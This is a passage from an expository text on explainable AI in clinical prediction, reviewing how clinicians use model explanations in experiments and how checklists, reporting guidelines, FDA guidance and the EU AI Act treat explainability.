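A surgeon who can predict the infection score's output still has to decide whether to operate. By Murdoch's definition, an explanation is relevant if it gives this surgeon insight into that decision. The same explanation may not help a patient or a researcher, so relevance has to be judged for each audience and task. Researchers have asked clinicians what they want from explanations and tested in experiments whether explanations improve their decisions.

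### One model, several audiences

In Loftus and colleagues' surgical example, a researcher wants better features for the algorithm, while a patient wants to know which risk factors to change. The researcher only needs to know which features predict the outcome. Suppose again that every patient on steroids also takes a stomach-protecting drug and nobody else does. If a hospital records the stomach drug well but steroid use poorly, the researcher can use the stomach drug as a feature instead without losing accuracy. But a patient who stopped taking the stomach drug would not lower her risk of infection.

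The philosophers Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) point out in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* that an explanation written for software auditors gives most doctors almost no insight, while one simple enough for patients may tell doctors little. They quote the philosopher Zednik, who describes "many Black Box Problems—one for every stakeholder".

Even people in the same profession can need different things from the same tool. Hatherley and colleagues describe interviews by Cai and colleagues about software that marks suspicious areas on pathology images. Some participants wanted it to be as accurate as possible. Others wanted it only to draw their attention to areas they would then examine themselves, and one of them said it didn't have to be very accurate. A pathologist who uses the software this way may care more about why it marked an area than about how often it is right.

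### When patients read importance as cause

A patient who asks which risk factors to change is asking about causes. Loftus and colleagues note that the PDR framework does not address causation.

The infection model predicts a 50% risk for the patient in the oldest age band who takes steroids and has no diabetes. For the same patient without steroids, it would predict 11.9%. The patient could naturally but mistakenly conclude that stopping the drug would remove most of the risk.

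Suppose, however, that everyone who takes steroids does so for an inflammatory disease that no other patient has. The disease adds 1.4 to the log odds of infection, and the drug adds 0.6. The model has no feature for the disease, so it learns a weight of 2.0 for steroids. Its predictions are correct, and so is an explanation that reports the weight as 2.0. But if the patient stopped taking the drug, the log odds would fall only from 0 to −0.6, for a risk of 35.4%. The figure of 11.9% applies to people of the same age who never had the disease. Stopping the drug might also worsen the disease, which could raise the risk.

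Bilodeau and colleagues recommend recalculating the model's output with one feature changed to see exactly how the model responds. This does not solve this problem, because the patient wants to know how her body would respond. The asthma finding in the pneumonia data is an extreme case, in which the model predicted a lower risk for asthma patients because of the care they received.

Importance scores can also make a real cause look trivial. In the simulated kidney data of Carriero and colleagues, smoking was a real cause but ranked last. A patient who saw that ranking might decide there was little point in quitting.

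A doctor can give better advice by using the model to estimate the patient's current risk and a clinical trial to estimate the effect of a change. The infection model predicts a risk of 23.1% for a patient in the oldest band who has diabetes and takes no steroids. If a trial found that better control of blood glucose before surgery cuts the odds of infection by a third, this patient's risk would fall to about 16.7%, provided the trial's result applied to patients like her. No explanation of the model could have led to this advice, because the model's inputs include whether a patient has diabetes but not how well she controls it.

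Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, doubts that patients should receive explanations of a model's output. He thinks interpreting charts and statistical summaries is too much of a burden for them. He would instead tell patients how the model works in general, through a consent form or a clinician acting as a mediator. This would make patients less likely to misread a chart, but the clinician would then have to avoid the same mistake when a patient asks how to lower her risk.

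### What clinicians ask for

*What clinicians want* (Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2019) is an early and often cited survey of clinicians. It found that they want to know which patient characteristics determine a model's output, according to *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024). This is a request for feature importance, and later studies have found similar wishes.

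Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, questioned 23 doctors, nurses and other professionals who treated cancer patients with COVID-19. Twenty wanted to know which features had contributed to a recommendation. Twenty-two wanted to know how uncertain it was, and ten of these strongly agreed that they did, the most for any question. Wysocki and colleagues suggest that clinicians may value uncertainty more than feature contributions, but they found no statistically significant difference. The participants were clearly less interested in the mathematics behind the model.

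Such surveys record what clinicians expect to find useful, but they do not show whether having it improves their decisions. The same researchers went on to test this.

### CORONET and the patients it was not built for

CORONET is an online tool that helps clinicians decide whether to admit a cancer patient with COVID-19 to hospital. It uses a random forest of more than 100 decision trees to predict a score from 0 to 3, where 0 means discharge, 1 means admission, 2 means admission and needing oxygen, and 3 means death. It recommends admission for scores above 1.0 and warns of severe illness for scores above 2.3.

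The tool explains its recommendation with two charts. The first shows the scores and true outcomes of all patients in the development data, with a star for the current patient. Some patients who died had scores below the admission threshold, so the chart shows that the tool can be wrong. The second is a bar chart of SHAP values, which shows how each feature moved the current patient's score towards admission or discharge.

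Wysocki and colleagues assessed these explanations using the PDR framework. They claim the explanations are relevant because the charts show clinicians which characteristics drive a recommendation and how the patient compares with others. The model has more than 100 trees, too many for anyone to work through, so they do not claim simulatability. The developers checked descriptive accuracy themselves but left it out of the display to avoid overloading people, so users cannot judge it.

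The 23 participants then decided whether to admit or discharge ten invented patients. For the first five they saw only the score and recommendation, and for the other five they also saw the two charts. On average, the explanations did not significantly change satisfaction, trust or reported understanding, but some people's responses differed widely. About a third of participants were more satisfied with the explanations and about a quarter were less satisfied. When asked how well they understood why the tool made wrong recommendations, 57% reported no change and 17% said they understood less.

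The researchers had made sure that the tool would wrongly recommend discharge for two of the patients. One, Daniel, had kidney problems and tumour lysis syndrome, a dangerous complication in which dying cancer cells release their contents into the blood. The other, Christine, needed admission because of her recent chemotherapy. CORONET assesses only the severity of COVID-19, so it missed both problems. Fifteen of the 23 participants discharged Daniel, whose recommendation came without an explanation, and 11 discharged Christine, whose recommendation came with one. When the tool was right, participants made the correct decision almost 90% of the time.

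The smaller number of errors for Christine is weak evidence that explanations help, because the difference is four people, between two different patients whom everyone saw in the same order. The median time people took to disagree with the tool rose from 61 seconds to 84 with explanations, which Wysocki and colleagues see as a sign of closer reflection, but the increase was not statistically significant. Agreeing with the tool became faster, from 48 seconds to 38, which could mean that explanations made people less careful or that they had got used to the task.

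The experiment also casts doubt on the claim of relevance. A SHAP chart divides a score among the features the model uses, so it has no bar for an emergency that isn't among them. For Daniel and Christine, clinicians most needed to know that CORONET does not account for complications of cancer treatment. They could have learned that from one sentence, without any explanation of how the model calculates its score.

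### Two studies of melanoma diagnosis

The most comparable experiments tested whether explanations help dermatologists tell melanomas from harmless moles. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues trained a neural network on 3,611 skin images in which 14 dermatologists had marked the features that experts use, such as grey patterns or thick branched lines. The network detects these features and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two that indicate the disease. Its explanation lists the features and outlines them on the image, so doctors can check whether each feature is present.

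In the 2024 study, clinicians diagnosed images first without help, then with the network's diagnoses, and finally with its diagnoses and explanations. The same researchers repeated the comparison with an improved network in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025). Both studies measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of melanomas and the share of moles that people diagnosed correctly.

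| | 2024 study | 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 116 | 76 |
| Balanced accuracy of the network | 81% | 86.5% |
| Participants with diagnoses only | 72.3% | 79.9% |
| Participants with diagnoses and explanations | 73.2% | 82.7% |
| Participants who improved, got worse, stayed the same | 52, 34, 30 | 34, 20, 22 |

The gain was not statistically significant in 2024 (P = 0.34) but was in 2025 (P = 0.013). In the earlier study, the network's diagnoses alone had raised accuracy from 66.2% to 72.3%, so the explanation contributed very little of the benefit.

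The researchers offer several reasons for the different results. In 2024, participants also had to rate their confidence and trust for every image, which may have distracted them. They saw every feature the network had detected, including doubtful ones, while those in 2025 saw only the one it was most confident about. The later network was also more accurate. But judging by the reported P values, the difference between a gain of 0.9 points and one of 2.8 could easily be due to chance.

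The 2025 result is also less secure than its P value suggests. Each dermatologist diagnosed 16 images, so a gain of 2.8 percentage points means about one more correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists. They all saw the same images in the same order in both phases, which were at least two weeks apart, and the phase with explanations always came second. Chanda and colleagues cite evidence that doctors remember few medical images. But the study, like Hase and Bansal's experiment, had no control group to show how much of the gain came from practice.

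The researchers also changed how the explanation relates to the diagnosis. The 2024 network derived its diagnosis from the features it listed. The 2025 network has separate outputs for the diagnosis and the features, which allowed the researchers to train the diagnosis on many more images. The two outputs share most of the network, but the diagnosis no longer follows from the listed features by a rule. The 2025 explanations, which significantly improved accuracy when the 2024 ones had not, are therefore less certain to be true of the model.

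### Radiologists and a language model's reasoning

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of practice by giving each participant at most one kind of help. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups, all of which diagnosed the same 20 cases from short descriptions and scans. One group had no help. The other three saw advice from GPT-4, first released in 2023, each in a different form: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

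Radiologists who saw the reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than the group without help, 7.2 points higher than the group given the unexplained diagnosis and 9.7 points higher than the group given the list. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists recognize GPT-4's mistakes.

But the groups did not receive equally good advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and in 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. That difference of one case in 20 could by itself add up to five percentage points to a radiologist's accuracy. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only cases in which the advice was equally right or wrong in all groups, and found no significant effect of the reasoning. They point out that this excludes cases in which the advice could have made the most difference. A separate analysis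 included all cases and adjusted for whether the advice was correct, and in it the reasoning still had an advantage.

Radiologists' responses to wrong advice support only part of the researchers' account. When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw its reasoning still followed it 30% of the time. Those who saw a diagnosis without an explanation followed wrong advice 25% to 31% of the time, depending on whether the few words that came with it were correct. So seeing the reasoning did not make radiologists noticeably better at rejecting mistakes.

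The list of five was much worse. When its first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists still followed it in 63% to 80% of cases. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a long list looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of other possibilities. The result is surprising because listing alternative diagnoses is standard medical practice and should guard against settling on one too soon. Evidently, an explanation can do harm even when its format is familiar to clinicians.

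### Faulty explanations and biased models

If clinicians use an explanation to check advice, a false explanation should make them suspicious. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a neural network that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients. Eight clinicians chose doses for 40 cases, first without help, then with the recommended dose, and finally with the recommended dose and an explanation.

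Their average difference from the doses chosen by an expert panel fell from 1.14 units without help to 1.01 with the recommendation and 0.89 with the explanation. The drop from 1.01 to 0.89 was not statistically significant. Confidence rose significantly, from 7.18 out of 10 without help to 7.79 with the recommendation and 8.49 with the explanation.

For ten cases, the researchers replaced the explanations with false ones by shuffling which feature had which effect, without telling the clinicians. They measured the benefit with a score that combined accuracy and confidence. False explanations reduced the benefit and sometimes turned it into harm, especially for clinicians with one to three years of experience. The clinicians had the same kind of recommendation as before, so the false explanations must have influenced them. An experienced colleague could probably have warned the juniors that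 the explanations made no medical sense, but hospitals often intend such tools for times when one isn't available.

Errors in a plausible explanation would be harder to catch, and the study's own explanations have this weakness. He and colleagues started with a method based on Shapley values and added constraints to make the results agree with medical knowledge. For example, one constraint reduced the importance assigned to missing records, and another gave more weight to the blood glucose readings that doctors consider most relevant for a given dose. This raised the overlap between the explanations' top ten items and the experts' choices from 58.6% to 80.6%. But the constraints changed only the explanations, not the network, so if the network relied on which records were missing, the final explanation could hide it.

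In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 US hospital clinicians to diagnose the causes of acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Predictions from an ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with a heatmap explaining the model's diagnosis. Predictions from models that the researchers had deliberately biased, for instance towards pneumonia in older patients, lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without a heatmap and by 9.1 points with one. The difference between these two drops was not statistically significant.

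The heatmaps should have been most useful for the biased models, since they could have shown that the model was using the wrong part of the image. But to benefit from them, clinicians had to notice this, realize what it meant and discard a diagnosis they had already seen. The result suggests that hospitals should not rely on individual doctors to discover a model's bias from explanations during their normal work.

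### Why greater agreement can look like better judgement

A rise in doctors' accuracy does not prove that they have become better at judging a model's advice. Suppose a model makes a yes-or-no diagnosis and is right for 80 of 100 patients. Doctors agree with it 80% of the time when it is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong, so they diagnose 64 + 8 = 72 patients correctly. Now suppose explanations make the model more persuasive, and agreement rises to 85% when it is right and 70% when it is wrong. The doctors then diagnose 68 + 6 = 74 patients correctly, although they have become worse at spotting the model's mistakes.

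With a model that is right for only 60 patients, the same change would lower the number of correct diagnoses from 64 to 63. So an explanation that only persuades people to agree with the model will help when the model is good and do harm when it is poor. This may be one reason studies of different models reach different results. In the 2024 melanoma study, agreement with the network rose from 77.1% to 79.5% when explanations were added. Agreement with the network's wrong diagnoses also appeared to rise, from 63.0% to 67.9%, but that increase was not statistically significant. To tell persuasion from better judgement, researchers have to report agreement with right and wrong advice separately and include enough wrong advice to measure how often people agree with it.

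Confidence and trust are even less reliable signs of a benefit. In the same study, explanations increased participants' confidence in their own diagnoses by 12% on average and their trust in the network by 18%, while accuracy barely changed. Greater confidence would help doctors tell which cases needed a second opinion if it grew mainly for correct diagnoses, but if it grows equally for wrong ones, fewer patients may get the second opinion they need. Participants could also see when the network was uncertain about a diagnosis, which should have lowered their trust, but they trusted it as much then (6.96) as when it was confident (6.95). This suggests that clinicians may ask for information about uncertainty and then not use it.

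Results differ on whether explanations help experienced or junior clinicians more. In the 2024 study, dermatologists with more experience benefited slightly more, but the 2025 study found no such pattern, and in the insulin study only the junior clinicians became significantly more accurate. Either pattern is possible, since experts may be better at checking an explanation and beginners have more to learn from it. The groups in most of these studies are too small to settle the question.

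The kind of explanation may also matter. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Explanations that showed similar cases or named medical concepts improved both clinicians' opinions and measured outcomes in several studies. Heatmaps and other attributions more often improved opinions, but their effects on decisions were less clear. This may be because a dermatologist can check whether a named feature is present but has to guess what the network detected in a highlighted area. However, the reviewers call the evidence "methodologically fragile" and count any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias, which would include the insulin study.

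### Should hospitals insist on explanations?

Some philosophers and doctors conclude that hospitals should demand proof that a model works and worry less about explanations. London's *Artificial intelligence and black-box medical decisions* (2019) makes this case by comparing models with drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still do not know exactly how lithium stabilizes mood. They rely on evidence that patients get better, and London argues that hospitals should test models the same way, preferably in randomized trials. A simpler model that is less accurate may lead to more patients being harmed, and he calls a general preference for such models "a lethal prejudice" unless some other benefit to patients makes up for the lost accuracy. Patients may agree with him. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study of two citizens'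 juries, whose members were less inclined to favor explanations over accuracy in healthcare than in other fields.

Grote replies that a model's results transfer less reliably than a drug's. A model can fail at another hospital in the same city if the patients, cameras or record-keeping are different. He gives the example of a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists during development but could not grade many images from a hospital in Thailand because of poor lighting. Grote also objects that London leaves clinicians with little to do except defer to the model, and that good average performance does not guarantee a correct answer for an individual patient.

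Grote's first objection is a reason to test a model at every hospital that wants to use it, which London could accept. An explanation might not have predicted the trouble with the lighting, and Grote himself says that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work in new places. A model that passes its tests for the wrong reason is a harder case for London. The pneumonia model could have done so despite its asthma term. The researchers found the error by reading the model. A randomized trial in which the model decided who went home could also have exposed it, but only by putting patients with asthma at risk.

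In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) criticize the explanations themselves. They argue that thorough validation, both on patients like those in the training data and on patients from elsewhere, can establish whether a model is reliable while avoiding the problems that explanations bring. Their argument is strongest at the bedside, because a doctor who sees a heatmap cannot tell whether it accurately describes the model, while a hospital can count the model's errors over thousands of patients.

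Chanda, Hauser and colleagues agree that validation matters but argue that doctors also need transparency to build justified trust and improve their diagnoses. Their own 2024 experiment gives this argument little support, since trust increased but accuracy did not. Validation also has a limitation, because a doctor cannot tell from an error rate for all patients whether the model suits an unusual one. For CORONET, a list of what the model leaves out would have addressed much of this limitation, and it would be easier to verify than a heatmap.

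Hatherley and colleagues defend interpretability by considering how doctors respond to a model's output. An accurate diagnosis does not help a patient if the doctor ignores it, and studies of algorithm aversion find that people are more likely to reject advice from a system they regard as opaque. Suppose doctors alone diagnose 75% of patients correctly, a black box 90% and an interpretable model 86%. If doctors accept the black box's answer for 50% of patients and the interpretable model's for 90%, without regard to whether it is right, they will be correct for 82.5% of patients with the black box and 84.9% with the interpretable model, so the less accurate model would serve patients better. Hatherley and colleagues do not want to ban black boxes, and they also cite Rudin's argument that the loss of accuracy may often be avoidable.

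This argument depends on how often doctors would reject the black box. If they accepted the two models' answers about as often as participants in the 2024 melanoma study agreed with the network (77.1% without explanations and 79.5% with them), the black box would come out ahead, 86.6% to 83.7%. The CORONET experiment also suggests that doctors can be too willing to follow unexplained advice. Still, participants in an experiment may consider advice that they would ignore on a busy ward. Most of the experiments in this section compared the same model with and without an explanation, so they do not directly test the choice between a black box and a simpler model. A hospital could test that choice by giving each model to half of its doctors and comparing how their patients fare.

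Grote looks for a position between these views. He distinguishes a strong form of interpretability by design, which uses only simple models, from a moderate form, which combines a neural network with parts that people can understand. He doubts that the strong form is feasible in clinical medicine, where most recent advances have come from deep learning. His example of the moderate form is a network by Barnett and colleagues that examines mammograms and imitates how radiologists reason from earlier cases. Grote argues that such models avoid a basic weakness of heatmaps, which highlight a region of an image without showing what in it matters. A radiologist who disagrees with the network's output could say which step she disputes.

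Critics can reply that the most difficult step remains hidden. If a network reports that a lesion resembles an earlier cancer, the radiologist can compare the two images, but she can't see how the network measured the resemblance, which might reflect the brightness of the scan, for example. Developers who want more accuracy may also loosen the link between the readable part and the diagnosis, as happened with the melanoma networks between 2024 and 2025. A hospital that buys such a system should therefore ask whether the diagnosis depends on the features or cases the system displays. The developer could test this by removing a displayed feature from the image and checking whether the diagnosis changes.

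## Grading a clinical model: checklists, reporting rules and regulation

Before a hospital buys a model or a journal publishes one, it may need to judge whether the model is explainable. Checklists, reporting guidelines and laws set conditions for this judgment, but they use "explainable" in different senses.

### How Loftus and colleagues graded eight algorithms

To try out their checklist, Loftus and colleagues took the 20 most cited articles on medical AI from an earlier analysis and kept the eight that described an algorithm. Three raters graded each algorithm on all six properties, and the majority vote decided each grade. The table shows the grades for two of the properties.

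| First author | Task | Explainable | Reproducible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gulshan | Detecting diabetic eye disease | No | No |
| Iorio | Predicting which drugs a tumour will respond to | Yes | No |
| Kamnitsas | Outlining lesions in brain scans | Yes | Yes |
| Ott | Predicting what binds to certain immune proteins | No | Yes |
| Savova | Extracting information from clinical notes | No | Yes |
| Tajbakhsh | Analysing several kinds of medical image | No | No |
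| Wolfe | Identifying fibromyalgia and grading its severity | Yes | No |
| Xiong | Predicting how cells splice RNA | Yes | No |

On the checklist, "Yes" means every criterion is either met or not applicable, and "No" means none is met. Kamnitsas's algorithm received a "Yes", but it is a deep neural network, and no clinician could work through its calculation mentally. The raters must therefore have either treated simulatability as not applicable or not used all four criteria. The checklist doesn't say when a criterion is not applicable. If raters may set simulatability aside because a model is too complex, no model can fail the criterion for that reason. Wolfe's fibromyalgia criteria, which a doctor applies by counting painful areas and scoring a few symptoms, also received a "Yes".

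Some of the "No" verdicts are also puzzling. The raters counted Ott's and Savova's algorithms as reproducible, so the developers had shared them with other researchers, unless the raters considered that criterion not applicable. Anyone with a trained algorithm can usually look up the numbers it has learned, and the checklist gives "weights in a neural network" as an example of descriptive accuracy. On that reading, the raters should have judged both algorithms at least partially explainable.

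The grade "Partially" does not appear in the published results, although five of the six properties have more than one criterion. The raters may have judged each property as a whole, perhaps using the abstract's definition of explainable, which requires only feature importance. Readers cannot tell whether they did, because the article gives no grades for individual criteria. The checklist has a column for recording where a paper provides the evidence for each criterion, so a completed copy for each algorithm would have made this clear.

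### What the agreement between raters shows

Loftus and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.708, which they interpret as substantial agreement. Kappa is calculated as

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

so it is 1 if the raters always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as chance would produce. Observed agreement is the share of pairs of raters who gave the same grade.

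The reported figure covers the whole checklist, and some properties were probably much easier to grade than explainability. All eight algorithms counted as precise, and "dynamic" did not apply to any of them. Without "dynamic", there are 40 verdicts, 26 "Yes" and 14 "No". If the three raters were unanimous on 32 of them but split two to one on all eight verdicts about explainability, only one pair of raters in three would agree on each explainability verdict, and observed agreement across all 40 would be 86.7%. Chance agreement would be 0.65² + 0.35², or 54.5%, and kappa would be 0.71.

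Kappa for explainability alone would be −0.33, which is worse than chance. This extreme case is unlikely, but the published figure does not rule it out. A separate kappa for each property would show whether people can apply the explainability criteria consistently.

### Which criteria imply which

If each of the four criteria is either met or not met, 14 of the 16 possible combinations produce the verdict "Partially". Some of these 14 cannot occur under Murdoch and colleagues' definition of descriptive accuracy, because the rules a clinician follows to simulate a model also describe it exactly. This holds only if the clinician and the computer use the same model. It would not hold if surgeons added up the rounded infection score while the hospital's computer ran the full formula.

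A model can have a complete description and still be too large to simulate, as the pneumonia model is. Feature importance scores don't guarantee either property, because two different models can have the same scores. An exact formula doesn't provide an importance ranking for a population, because the ranking also depends on how common each feature is.

Relevance does not follow from any of the other three criteria. The exact formula of the infection model is of little use to a patient who wants to know whether to stop taking steroids. But a statement of what CORONET leaves out would have been relevant to its users without meeting any of the others.

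If simulatability requires descriptive accuracy and the criteria are otherwise independent, 12 combinations of met and unmet criteria remain, and ten of them would receive the verdict "Partially". A hospital that needs a model its doctors can check by hand cannot tell from that verdict whether a model meets this need.

### Five models compared

The following table grades five models on each criterion separately. It uses Murdoch's definitions of descriptive accuracy and relevance rather than the checklist's.

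| Model | Feature importance | Descriptive accuracy | Simulatability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infection model | Yes: exact attributions are easy to calculate, but the ranking depends on the method | Yes: four numbers describe it completely | Partly: the log odds are easy to add up, but the risk requires a table or calculator | Depends on the question: helps a surgeon compare patients' risks, but does not show what stopping steroids would do |
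| Stroke rule list | No: the order of the lines determines which rule applies, not how much each feature matters | Yes: the list is the model | Yes: seven lines and no arithmetic | Not tested: gives a doctor a risk and the reason for it, but its effect on treatment decisions is unknown |
| Pneumonia additive model | Yes: developers can score each term in several ways | Yes: the graphs show every term | No: up to 56 values to add | Yes for developers, who found the asthma problem; not tested at the bedside |
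| DeepSOFA | No: the heatmaps give weights to hours, not to variables | Not shown: a large attention weight may have little effect on the output | No: a recurrent network with 14 hourly inputs | Doubtful: a doctor needs to know which measurement raised the risk |
| Language model with written reasoning | No: the text may mention reasons but does not score them | Not guaranteed: the text can omit what decided the answer | No: far too many weights, and explanations barely helped people predict GPT-4's answers | Mixed: radiologists were more accurate with the reasoning, but still followed much of the wrong advice |

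A single rating would hide most of these differences. Under the checklist's rules, the rule list and the pneumonia model would both be rated partially explainable. DeepSOFA could get the same rating, because a rater might accept its heatmaps as feature importance and its weights as descriptive accuracy. But developers can read and repair every term of the pneumonia model, which they cannot do with DeepSOFA.

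The entry in several cells is that nobody has tested or shown the property. The checklist has no such option, so a rater has to choose "Yes", "No" or "N/A". The difference between an untested explanation and one that has failed a test matters to a hospital, because the hospital can ask the developer to run the missing test before it buys the model.

### How often published studies include an explanation

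The share of studies that report an explanation varies widely between fields. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* (Mazza, Neri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 75 studies of models that predict death and other outcomes in intensive care patients with sepsis, and 64 (85%) reported some form of explainability. In *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, 16 of 169 studies (9%) did.

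Part of this gap may come from how the reviewers selected and coded the studies. The sepsis reviewers excluded studies that evaluated only conventional regression, so most of the remaining models were probably complex enough that their developers saw a need to explain them. The kidney reviewers counted feature importance, SHAP, LIME and other interpretable methods only if the paper explicitly reported them. A study that published a short formula and ran no explanation software could therefore count as having no explanation, even though its readers could work through the whole model.

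Neither figure shows how many explanations were accurate or useful. The sepsis studies also often lacked evidence that the model worked. Only 27 reported external validation, meaning a test on patients from another source, and only 38 reported calibration. At least 37 studies therefore explained a model without reporting external validation, and at least 26 did so without reporting calibration. Three studies tested a model prospectively. Mazza and colleagues judged 45 of the 75 studies to be at high risk of bias.

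### Reporting guidelines

Researchers who develop a clinical prediction model often follow TRIPOD+AI (Collins and colleagues, 2024), a reporting guideline for such models. Under this guideline, they should provide enough of the model, for example as a formula or code, for others to calculate predictions for new patients. This requirement comes closest to the checklist's version of descriptive accuracy, though for a neural network the result might be a file that people can run but can't interpret.

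TRIPOD+AI does not require that a model be simulatable or that developers test whether an explanation is true of the model. *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* describes TRIPOD+AI's focus as methodological completeness rather than interpretability, and recommends additional checks, including whether a model's most influential features have a plausible link to the outcome. A model fails this check if its key explanations depend mainly on features without such a link.

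This check could miss the asthma fault in the pneumonia model, because asthma obviously affects the lungs. So reviewers also have to check the direction of each effect and the reason for it.

Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2025), in *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, propose a 14-item checklist for explainable AI (XAI) that deals only with explanations. They based it on a qualitative study and earlier research, and describe it as provisional until a wider group of experts has revised it. Developers first state the purpose of the explanations. Clinicians then use four-point scales to rate how relevant, coherent and actionable the explanations are. Other items cover the explanations' stability, causal validity and limitations, and their use in finding bias or other faults in the model.

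CLIX-M deals mainly with relevance and plausibility, and no item requires simulatability. Its "correctness" item measures the share of explanations that match a ground truth. For images, Brankovic and colleagues suggest measuring overlap with the known location of the abnormality, as in the saliency map studies. By this measure, a heatmap that correctly showed a classifier's reliance on the background would count as incorrect. Brankovic and colleagues also give an example in which explanations have only 40% agreement with the ground truth, although an expert considers the main features clinically relevant. Developers would still have to test such explanations against the model to see whether they describe it accurately.

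Relevance can also conflict with descriptive accuracy. Brankovic and colleagues recommend that dashboards for clinicians show only highly relevant features that clinicians can act on, with others available as optional context. They would leave out length of stay, for example, because a long stay indicates higher risk but clinicians cannot act on it.

By the same reasoning, a SHAP chart for the infection model would leave out age. For the patient in the oldest age band who takes steroids and has no diabetes, the remaining bars are +1.96 for steroids and −0.2 for diabetes. Added to the baseline of −2.26, they give log odds of −0.5, or a risk of 37.8%, while the model predicts 50%. The chart would not account for the prediction, and a surgeon might suspect an error. A dashboard could avoid this by showing one combined bar for everything the clinician cannot change.

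### The US rule on independent review

In the United States, explainability can help determine whether the FDA regulates a piece of software as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that supports clinical decisions if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as heart tracings.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a diagnosis or a single laboratory result.
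- It supports a health professional's decision about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
- It enables the professional to review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software.

The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, explains how the agency currently interprets these conditions but is not legally binding. Software that fails a condition remains subject to the FDA's rules for devices, so a black box can still reach the market as a device. An image classifier remains a device however well its developer explains it.

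To satisfy the condition on independent review, the FDA recommends that developers state the software's purpose, its intended users and patients, and the information it needs. It also recommends that they describe in plain language how they developed and tested the algorithm, including which patients the data came from and where performance might be poor, and that the software identify missing or unexpected data for each patient.

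In one of the FDA's examples, software uses a patient's medical record and mammogram report to suggest follow-up options. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinics. The software fails the condition because it doesn't properly disclose its inputs, the developer gives too little detail about the training and test data, and clinicians cannot see "the key variables that influenced the recommendations", which are a form of feature importance.

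Of the four criteria, the FDA's condition mostly concerns relevance to a health professional. It does not require simulatability, since a developer may summarize the use of machine learning in general terms. The guidance says developers may need to test usability, but it does not describe a test of whether the listed variables drove the recommendation. A clinician who reviews the list could therefore be satisfied with one that is plausible but false.

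The FDA does not consider the independent review condition met if the software supports an urgent decision, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the software's advice, and people rely more on automated advice when they are in a hurry. The National Law Review notes that the 2026 guidance removed most of the language treating urgency as a failure of the third condition and added urgency to the discussion of independent review.

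As a result, even a simulatable model can still be a device. The FDA would continue to regulate software that predicts a cardiovascular event within the next 24 hours. It might treat software that calculates the 2HELPS2B seizure score the same way, even though doctors can easily check the score's six items. DeepSOFA would very probably be a device, since the FDA's examples of devices include software that analyses hourly measurements to detect patients who are getting worse.

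The infection model has a better chance of avoiding regulation. It uses ordinary medical information, and surgeons could review it well before a planned operation. It resembles one of the FDA's examples, software that estimates the risk of death and complications after a lung transplant to help with planning. Such software gives one specific output instead of a list of options, so it would normally fail the third condition. But the FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This applies only to software for health professionals, so the model would meet the definition of a device if the hospital gave it directly to patients.

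### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposes duties on developers and users of systems it classes as high-risk, including many AI medical devices. Article 13 requires developers to make such a system transparent enough for the organization that uses it, such as a hospital, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The system's instructions for use must describe its accuracy and limitations and, where applicable, its ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output.

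Article 13 again mainly requires relevance, with the hospital as the audience. It does not prescribe a type of model or explanation. A points table, a set of curves or a SHAP chart might all comply if hospitals could use them to interpret the output. A developer would not have to choose a model that clinicians can simulate.

Article 86 lets a person ask for an explanation of a decision that an organization based on the output of certain high-risk systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, who must believe that these effects harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organization must then explain clearly and meaningfully what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were.

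This right covers only systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes emergency patient triage and decisions about eligibility for public healthcare. Many diagnostic and prognostic models are instead high-risk because they are medical devices that need an outside assessment, and Article 86 does not cover a system on that ground alone. A patient whose surgeon postponed an operation because of the infection model would therefore probably have no claim, while a patient whom a triage system placed low in the queue might.

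Where the right to an explanation applies, it concerns the decision as well as the model. A hospital could explain that the triage system assigned a low priority and that a nurse confirmed it after an examination, and say which symptoms mattered most. This might satisfy the patient without describing the model's calculation. A SHAP chart alone would probably not be enough, because it would leave out the nurse's part.

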